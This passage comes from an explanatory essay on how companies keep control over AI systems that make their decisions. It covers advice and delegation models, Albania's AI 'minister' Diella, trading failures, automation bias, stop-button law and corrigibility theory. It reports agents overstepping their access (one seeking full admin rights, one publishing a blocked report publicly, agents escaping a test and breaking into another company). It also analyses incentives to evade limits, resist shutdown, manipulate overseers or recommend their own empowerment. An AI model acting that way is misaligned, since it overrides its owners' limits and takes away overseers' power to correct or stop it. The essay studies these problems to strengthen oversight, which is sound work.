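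The company could also keep the final choice and treat the AI's figure as advice. If the AI reported its preferred amount, people who knew *b* could subtract it and find the right amount every time. But an AI that expected them to do this would inflate its figure, and they would have to discount it further. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that advice of this kind can convey only coarse information. With *b* = 0.1, the company can learn at most whether the right amount is above or below 0.3, and with *b* = 0.4 it learns nothing from the advice.

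| Arrangement | Average loss if *b* = 0.1 | Average loss if *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| People decide after hearing strategic advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The AI decides freely | 0.0100 | 0.160 |
| The AI decides under a ceiling of 1 − *b* | 0.0087 | 0.075 |

When the bias is small, the company does well to let the AI decide, and the ceiling removes about 13 percent of the remaining loss. When the bias is large, free delegation leads to nearly twice the loss of ignoring the AI, but using the AI with the ceiling is still slightly better than ignoring it. In both columns, the ceiling does better than full trust and better than having people make every final choice. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that requiring a person to approve everything is a poor way to keep control.

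The result depends on strong assumptions, and the most doubtful is that people know the AI's bias. Suppose the company believes that *b* is 0.1 and sets a ceiling of 0.9, but the true figure is 0.4. Its average loss is then 0.102, which is higher than if it had never consulted the AI. The result also assumes that the AI can't get around the ceiling. An AI that could split one large purchase into two small ones, or talk a manager into raising the ceiling, would be close to deciding freely.

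The example also puts every option on a single scale. That suits budgets and trading positions, where a maximum is a clear instruction. The choice of which business a company should be in has no such scale, so a board that wanted to limit that choice would have to list the acceptable businesses beforehand. To do that well, the directors would need some of the knowledge they were relying on the AI to supply.

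### How large the machine's advantage is

In both models, real authority moves to the machine because it has information that people don't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this advantage to stay small in most kinds of work when people have AI of their own. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people are mainly limited by their speed, which matters little in most jobs. Where speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people control the system as a whole. They think people already perform close to the limit in many other tasks, where most of the remaining error can't be removed because the events themselves are partly random.

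Their carefully worded predictions about geopolitical forecasting and persuasion are tests of this view. To refute the first, AI would have to "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They also admitted not knowing how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration, as when a forecaster is "90 percent sure" of things that happen only 70 percent of the time.

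In 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that people also enter. The win is evidence against the idea that good human forecasters are already near the limit, but it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded. One tournament is a small sample, and luck strongly affects who comes first. The AI's lead may also have been too small to matter, and individual entrants are easier to beat than a well-run team with tools. The prediction would fail if AI systems repeatedly beat such teams on geopolitical questions by a clear margin. If they did so mainly through better calibration, Narayanan and Kapoor might call that a minor human failing, but a company with money at stake would still prefer the AI's forecasts.

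The persuasion prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that existing experiments did not test this. In one experiment, participants gave up at most a £20 bonus to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily.

That objection also applies to the most striking result since. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Someone who gives to a good cause has not obviously acted against their own interest, so the result does not refute the prediction. It does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, because if experienced professionals were already close to the limit of persuasion,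 AI should not have been able to beat them by that much.

The narrower prediction may also be the wrong one to worry about for control over a company, because an AI adviser rarely needs to persuade directors to ruin themselves. It needs to persuade them that a plan is good for the company, which they want to believe anyway. Ordinary persuasive skill is enough for that, and it would make a biased adviser more dangerous to people who keep the final choice.

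But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both forecasting and persuasion, a team of experts with good software could match the best AI system on any question it studied. Such a team might need a week for each question, however, and a large company makes thousands of decisions a day. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority depends on who is informed when the decision comes up, and a person who could have become informed, given time, will still accept the recommendation. So even if assisted people can keep up with AI, they have real authority only over the decisions they take the time to study. They could feasibly keep the few decisions that set the goals and limits for all the others, but being able to do so doesn't ensure that they will.

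### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a computer program called Diella would join his government as minister for public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. Diella had begun as a chatbot on the government's website for public services, and appears on screen as a young woman in traditional dress. Tirana Times (2025) reported Rama's promise that tenders would become "100 percent free from corruption". *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025), a report on the Hungarian news site 444, said that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step.

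Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him denying that the government was delegating final decisions to the program and saying that its job was to process data quickly. In that role, it would advise the officials who choose who wins a contract rather than make the choice itself.

The law supports the smaller role, because the presidential decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike those provisions down, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution.

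The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the judges did not rule on the merits because they held that the provisions were not general rules of the kind they could review in such a case, and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. But the judges did describe Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and said the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. They added that using a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds the power remains responsible for whatever they do with AI.

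Two judges dissented. They thought the court should have decided the merits, because a minister must be a human being who can bear political and legal responsibility. They also did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the majority wanted public bodies to be able to suspend an AI system if someone might have manipulated its data.

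Officials still hold formal authority over Albanian tenders, and Diella does not seem to have acquired much real authority. In September 2026, a year after the announcement, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) summarised an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the public procurement agency had told the network that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications had only just been finished. A digital expert in Tirana told the Spanish news agency EFE that Diella was essentially a standard online service with a human face and a name.

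Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the state agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director is under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella for this, but the case still exposes a weakness in Rama's argument that software has no cousins to favour. People choose the program's data, write its instructions and maintain it, and they may have relatives or friends to favour. If Diella began to score bids, authority over contracts could pass to whoever could adjust the scores, while the public believed that a neutral machine was deciding.

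The government's latest plan gives AI more modest work. In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of central purchasing. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risk and prepare documents. Diella will also keep a virtual file on each business, so bidders will no longer have to gather their own paperwork. A second AI system, Gjoni, will join Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama says that the process will not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand.

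All of this work happens before a contract is awarded. A risk score can determine which bids an official examines closely, and an error in a company's file could spoil every bid that company makes. An official who sees only the score and the prepared documents would have trouble noticing the error. The losing company would have the motive and the knowledge to find it, if the promised manual check lets the company see its file and the reasons for its score.

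## What control requires when people no longer review each decision

Military ethicists faced this problem before most companies did, because a weapon that selects its own targets can act too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Campaigners demanded that such weapons stay under "meaningful human control", and some took this to mean that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rejected this test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) because a person can control something without being close to it in space or time. They proposed two other conditions, which they also applied to self-driving cars.

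They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in a situation, and would behave differently if those reasons or the facts were different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures without a mistake, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A long run of good results therefore doesn't prove that a system is tracking what its owners care about. A purchasing system might choose reliable suppliers for years only because the cheapest ones happened to be reliable.

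The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system both to understand what it can do and to realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition, even though no one has acted in bad faith. A company that buys AI could easily end up in the same position if the developer's engineers know where the model tends to fail but the executive who answers for the results has seen little more than a sales demonstration.

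Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful control while it pursues bad ends, and that people may disagree about whose reasons it should track. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that reasons don't always favour a single option. Two job applicants may be good in such different ways that neither is clearly better, but a hiring system still has to pick one. If it settles thousands of such cases the same way, its choices amount to a policy that its owners never chose.

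The two conditions also leave out the power to intervene. A system with no off-switch could meet both if it perfectly tracked what its owners wanted, and if its designer fully understood it and took the blame for its mistakes. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, but human control also requires that people be able to limit, correct and stop the system.

### Six requirements

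Tracking requires that people can revise the system's goals as their own reasons change. No system will track those reasons perfectly, so people also need limits that hold when it goes wrong, information that lets them notice the error, and a way to intervene before the damage is done. Some errors will still get through, so people must be able to undo what the system did and manage without it while they fix it. Tracing also requires a responsible person with enough authority to use these five means of control.

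Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists instruments that engineers already use for most of these purposes. The table adds certification, which comes from financial regulation.

| Requirement | Instrument | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that people can revise | Auditing how well the system meets its stated goals, before use and at intervals | The system passes by a shortcut, or the owners' aims have changed and nobody has restated them |
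| Enforced limits on actions and spending | Least privilege: access only to what the task needs | Permissions pile up, or several permitted actions add up to a forbidden one |
| Information people can use | Monitoring for unexpected behaviour | The warnings are too many, or go to people who don't read them |
| Intervention in time | Circuit breakers that stop the system at a set threshold | The threshold measures the wrong thing |
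| Reversibility, and the ability to manage without the system | Reversible actions, and fail-safes that return a faulty system to a safe state | Some actions can't be undone, or nobody left in the company can do the work |
| A responsible person | Certification by a named officer | The officer signs without understanding the system |

A limit is enforced only if it works when the system ignores it. Putting only $5,000 in an account enforces a spending limit, while telling the system to spend no more than $5,000 does not. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an employee who asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent instead tried to grant a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account, and an automatic check blocked it. If the agent's own account had lacked the power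 to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even without the check.

Of these requirements, the ability to manage without the system is probably the easiest to lose, because it costs money every year and produces nothing until something breaks. The company that dismissed its strategists can still legally switch off its AI adviser, but it has nobody left to make the decisions. Hospitals face a smaller version of this problem and rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail. A company could do the same by running a department without AI for a day to see what stops working.

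The table does not include human approval of every action. Narayanan and Kapoor give it only a small role, which makes sense given the time it would take. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in a day and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, the review takes more than eight hours. The company would need a full-time reviewer for every agent, and each decision would still get only 15 seconds of attention.

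### Securities trading

Computers already decide when and where to place most orders in the large stock markets, so trading has tested many of these instruments. The best-known failure is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A US fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, was instructed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* values the contracts at $4.1 billion. A sale of that size would usually take about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

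The 9 percent rule would have kept the sale slow on a calm day. But according to the joint report that US regulators' staff published that September, high-frequency traders were rapidly buying contracts and reselling them to one another. That raised trading volume, so the program sold faster as the market got worse. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 990 points, or about 9 percent, from where it began the day.

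At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51 while the price rose. Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out what has gone wrong, so the pause probably helped by letting new buy orders arrive before the next sale, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

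The pause covered only one market. Individual shares were still trading at absurd prices, some for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 such trades. People could reverse much of the damage only because every trade was recorded and the exchanges had the authority to cancel it.

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, was not so lucky on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. It stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested the function again. In July 2012 a technician installed new software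 on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

When the market opened, the eighth server began to fill orders without stopping, and in about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The SEC fined it $12 million.

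Knight had something in place for nearly every requirement in the table. Its systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from, and they had to remember the limits because the screen didn't display them.

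Knight also had no written procedure for an emergency. Its engineers intervened during those 45 minutes, but they misunderstood the problem and made it worse. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old fault there too. Elsewhere in the firm, Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain trading strategies that lost too much, but it hadn't put one on the router.

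An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to block erroneous orders, and orders above a preset financial limit, before they reached the market. It makes the chief executive responsible for reviewing these controls every year and certifying that they comply. Knight treated the certification as a formality, and the SEC found that its certificate for 2012 did not state that the controls complied.

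Regulators have since added more automatic limits. US exchanges now reject trades too far from a share's recent average price, usually by more than 5 or 10 percent, and pause trading in that share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the permitted range. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

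Halts can also backfire. China introduced market-wide trading halts on 4 January 2016 and suspended them that same week, after traders rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. People behave differently as they approach a publicly known threshold, and a capable AI system might too.

Much of this experience applies to an AI system that does a company's purchasing or pricing. The company can set limits at the point where money leaves the company, test that they block a payment, and decide beforehand who may switch the system off. None of Knight's mistakes depended on its router's lack of intelligence, so a company with a far more intelligent system could repeat them all.

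Other features of trading are harder to reproduce. A computer can check losses and positions against a limit within milliseconds, but no such number measures whether a company's hiring or legal strategy is going wrong. A bad strategy may also take years to become apparent, compared with minutes for a bad trade. Pausing a market for five minutes does little harm, but suddenly stopping a system that schedules surgery could hurt people. Nearly all share orders pass through exchanges and brokers that regulators supervise, but an AI agent can act through email, cloud services and other companies' software. Finally, a trading program doesn't look for another route when something blocks it, as an AI agent may. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead.

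### How well people supervise machines

Automatic limits can stop only what somebody thought to measure, so people still have to notice the rest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this gets harder as machines improve. Engineers automate everything they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely do the work lose the skill, and even well-motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. The situations left to the operator also tend to be unusual ones that require more skill than the routine work did.

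Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured a related effect, automation bias, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students do a simulated flight task, half of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also often followed it when it was wrong, even though they knew the other instruments were always right. The students had little at stake in the laboratory, and professionals might do better.

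Anthropic has published much larger sets of data on people who use AI agents at work. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action, but users could tell it to go ahead without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40 percent among people who had used it about 750 times. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

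Anthropic concluded that experienced users were still supervising the agent, but had switched from approving its actions to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but not every interruption is a safety check. Users most commonly interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent of cases), and another 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

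Anthropic also studied a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of the simplest tasks but in only 67 percent of complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Only 0.8 percent of the actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample. Claude itself made these classifications, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo.

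Approval looks much worse in the August 2026 data. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of the permission requests they saw. Most of these requests were probably for harmless actions, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people approve requests carelessly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

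The testers refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. If both the testers and the check had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 out of 1,053, only six more than the check alone.

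Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But the difference is so large that correcting for these problems probably wouldn't reverse the result. The result fits the findings of Bainbridge and of Skitka's team in other settings, and it confirms Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people who must approve everything start approving automatically.

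The same users were much less passive when Claude presented a whole plan before starting work, and rejected 39 percent of the plans. Some of those rejections surely reflected taste rather than caution, but people seem to exercise more judgement over a few large choices than over hundreds of small ones. This is an encouraging sign that people could keep making the decisions that set goals and limits.

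### Attempts to improve supervision

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. They also describe how this problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, simple summaries, which make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and argue for it without testing it in an experiment. Most of their evidence on lost skills comes from earlier research, some of it on people using AI for tasks quite unlike supervising an agent, such as writing essays.

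Their proposed remedies include changes to software and working hours. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, or check a finished batch of related actions instead of each one. Employers could rotate reviewers, require breaks, and have reviewers regularly do the work without AI. Nobody should grant an approval they gain from. Employers could also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. Anyone who misses a canary could then rest or retrain. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous commands was in effect a canary test, with a very poor result.

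*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, describes an experiment in which 199 people made decisions with AI advice. Participants who had to think before relying on the AI, for instance by making their own choice first, followed wrong advice less often than those who received the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, which suggests that companies selling AI will be slow to adopt them.

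Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested the effect of responsibility in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors than other students. Making people answerable for a decision settles whom to blame afterwards, and this result suggests that it also makes them decide more carefully, which supports the tracing condition.

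Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the user may not have followed. Others think that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that tired people don't read them. Their own remedies also have drawbacks. For example, tracking how long each reviewer spends on a decision is workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it may just wait before clicking "approve".

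Software can also do most of the reviewing, as it does in auto mode, which checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Users can add rules that it must never break. People then control the agent by setting limits instead of approving actions, much as the company does when it caps its warehouse budget.

The reviewing software makes mistakes too. The programmer Simon Willison, who agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval, pointed out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic examples designed to fool it. Anthropic says the check's miss rate on these examples fell from 12 percent to 7 percent after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes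 themselves.

Auto mode also returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in one session. This is sensible because repeated blocks suggest that something is wrong. But it leaves the hardest cases to a person who may not have approved anything for hours, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

### The law on oversight and stopping

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and parts of policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their abilities and limits, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. The people in charge must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, and they must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act requires the organisation using the system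 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, although when a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The article therefore comes close to the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. But whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how much authority a company gives it. A system that hires and dismisses employees is covered, while one that sets a company's prices and chooses its strategy generally isn't.

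These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

A legal duty to provide a stop button does not settle who should press it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a railway station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the clearly marked stop button beside him. He died ten days later. Anyone there was allowed to press the button, and the danger was far easier to recognise than a fault in an AI system. Perez argues that stopping AI therefore depends on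 institutions as much as on switches. The law has to settle who may stop a system, on what evidence, and when it may start again.

Only seven of the 40 laws and other instruments on AI that he examined in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop or when to restart. He also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm. In about 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. That share is probably too high for AI in general, because a system that someone stops early may never cause an incident worth reporting.

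In cases where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional authority when the harm was economic, social or informational, and mostly the technical means when the harm was physical or AI agents were involved. Both would matter for a company run largely by AI agents, because the harm would often be economic and the system would be hard to stop.

Control is harder when agents work across several companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings: a single organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. One organisation can stop all the agents only in the first setting. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems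 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. Hugging Face could defend only its own computers, while OpenAI, which had power over the agents, did not know it needed to use it.

Governments can sometimes stop a system through laws written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted a process set out in law and based on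 technical facts.

Perez wants such a process too. He proposes requiring companies to maintain a working way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Authorities would also have emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on and access to the evidence needed to justify a stop. Such powers could halt an agent whose owner cannot or will not act. But the order in June also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and a company that relied on one of those models for most of its decisions would have had to replace it or manage without it for up to 19 days.

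## Whether the system itself will accept limits and correction

Stop buttons and legal orders work best on a system that doesn't try to get around them. Knight Capital's router nearly bankrupted the firm in 45 minutes, but it didn't try to stop engineers from switching it off. A system that makes plans might, even without any fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from co-author Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. Staying on helps with almost any other task too.

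The same reasoning covers resources and goals. A purchasing system told to cut costs can cut them further with access to more suppliers and more computing power. It also has a reason to keep its instructions as they are. If the owners decide to pay more to suppliers who treat their workers well, the system will judge that change by its existing goal and rate it as bad. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that a better understanding of people doesn't remove the problem, because a system may know that its programmers meant something else and still rate the correction as a loss.

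The argument depends on several conditions. Programmers can easily make a simple program stop at the press of a button, and Soares and colleagues expect trouble only when a system can think of disabling the button or persuading people not to press it. The argument also assumes that the system picks whatever action scores best against a fixed goal. Language models learn a mixture of habits in training, and accepting correction can be one of them. Short tasks weaken the incentive to resist shutdown. A program that drafts tonight's orders gains nothing from existing next month, though it gains from finishing before anyone interrupts it.

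### A planner that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended this reasoning to tools that only give advice. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking such a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them, so for almost any goal, a very good plan is to let the tool carry it out. The plan might do this only as a side effect. It might also just arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. Armstrong regarded this as an indirect way of making the tool an agent, and a company that follows every plan from its AI adviser is already in that position.

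One objection is that such a planner must already be an agent. Karnofsky's Google Maps ranks routes without trying to get the driver to accept one, and a tool that schemed to have its plan adopted would need aims of its own. This defeats Armstrong's further claim that the tool might mislead its owner about where the plan leads. But a tool without aims of its own could still rank a plan that gives it more control above the others. Suppose a company asks for the cheapest way to pay its invoices, and an honest comparison of costs puts "let the AI approve them" at the top. The company agrees, and a month later it lets the AI approve contracts for the same reason.

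One of Armstrong's readers thought that people could avoid the problem by telling the tool to do a limited task and stop. Another replied that a tool could stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan might still turn it into an agent. A third worried that people would turn the tool into an agent themselves, through small changes that each looked sensible. That is probably the likelier danger for a company, and it exists even if the AI has no goals of its own. The directors could reserve for themselves any decision that widens the AI's powers, but they would still have to notice plans that do so as a side effect.

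### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though it would by default have a reason to resist. They set at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
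- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

An agent that notices its monitoring has failed and keeps working doesn't meet the third condition, even though it hasn't resisted anyone. A purchasing system that sets up a second agent with no off-switch doesn't meet the fourth.

Soares and colleagues doubted that programmers could make a system accept correction by penalising it for resisting. If a system has a reason to mislead people and is penalised for deception, it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted a system that had no reason to mislead anyone.

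### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a system that would accept correction by making it unsure what people want. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the person in charge; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the person, but it doesn't know for certain what that is.

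If the person always judges correctly, a robot whose goal is the person's good never loses by waiting. The person will stop the action only if it is bad, and in that case the robot's goal also favors stopping. Being switched off gives the robot information about its mistake.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Suppose also that the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot waits, it gets +10 when the action is good and the person allows it, and −10 when the action is bad and the person allows it by mistake. Waiting is therefore worth

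0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | The robot waits only if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |

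When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot waits only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. This is a problem for controlling an AI that makes most of a company's decisions, because companies delegate most where the AI is most reliable, which is also where uncertainty gives it the least reason to accept correction.

In some cases, it seems right for a machine to overrule a supervisor who is less reliable than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. But a robot decides whether to defer using its own estimate of its reliability, which may be wrong. Suppose a good outcome is worth 10, a bad one -10, and being switched off 0. The robot puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and its supervisor errs 10 percent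 of the time. The robot will act without waiting for her, which is worth 2 on average, when waiting would be worth 5.

A robot has more reason to defer to a human when a bad outcome would do more harm. If that outcome has a value of −100 instead of −10, a robot that is 95 percent confident will wait for the decision of anyone who errs less than about 34 percent of the time. Deference based on uncertainty could therefore last longest for rare decisions that might ruin a company, provided the system recognises which decisions those are.

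Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot less sure of everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot loses more usefulness when it has more options to choose from, as a system running a company would. They acknowledge that their robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

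Soares and colleagues had already raised a related objection. A system whose goal is to maximise people's satisfaction, but which is unsure what satisfies them, might test whether opiates or stimulants work better. Its programmers erred in choosing that goal, but the system is uncertain only about how to achieve it, so it might resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

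### Deference on other grounds

Accountants let auditors examine the books even when they are sure the figures are right, because being audited is part of the job. Several proposals aim to give AI a reason to defer that also doesn't depend on self-doubt.

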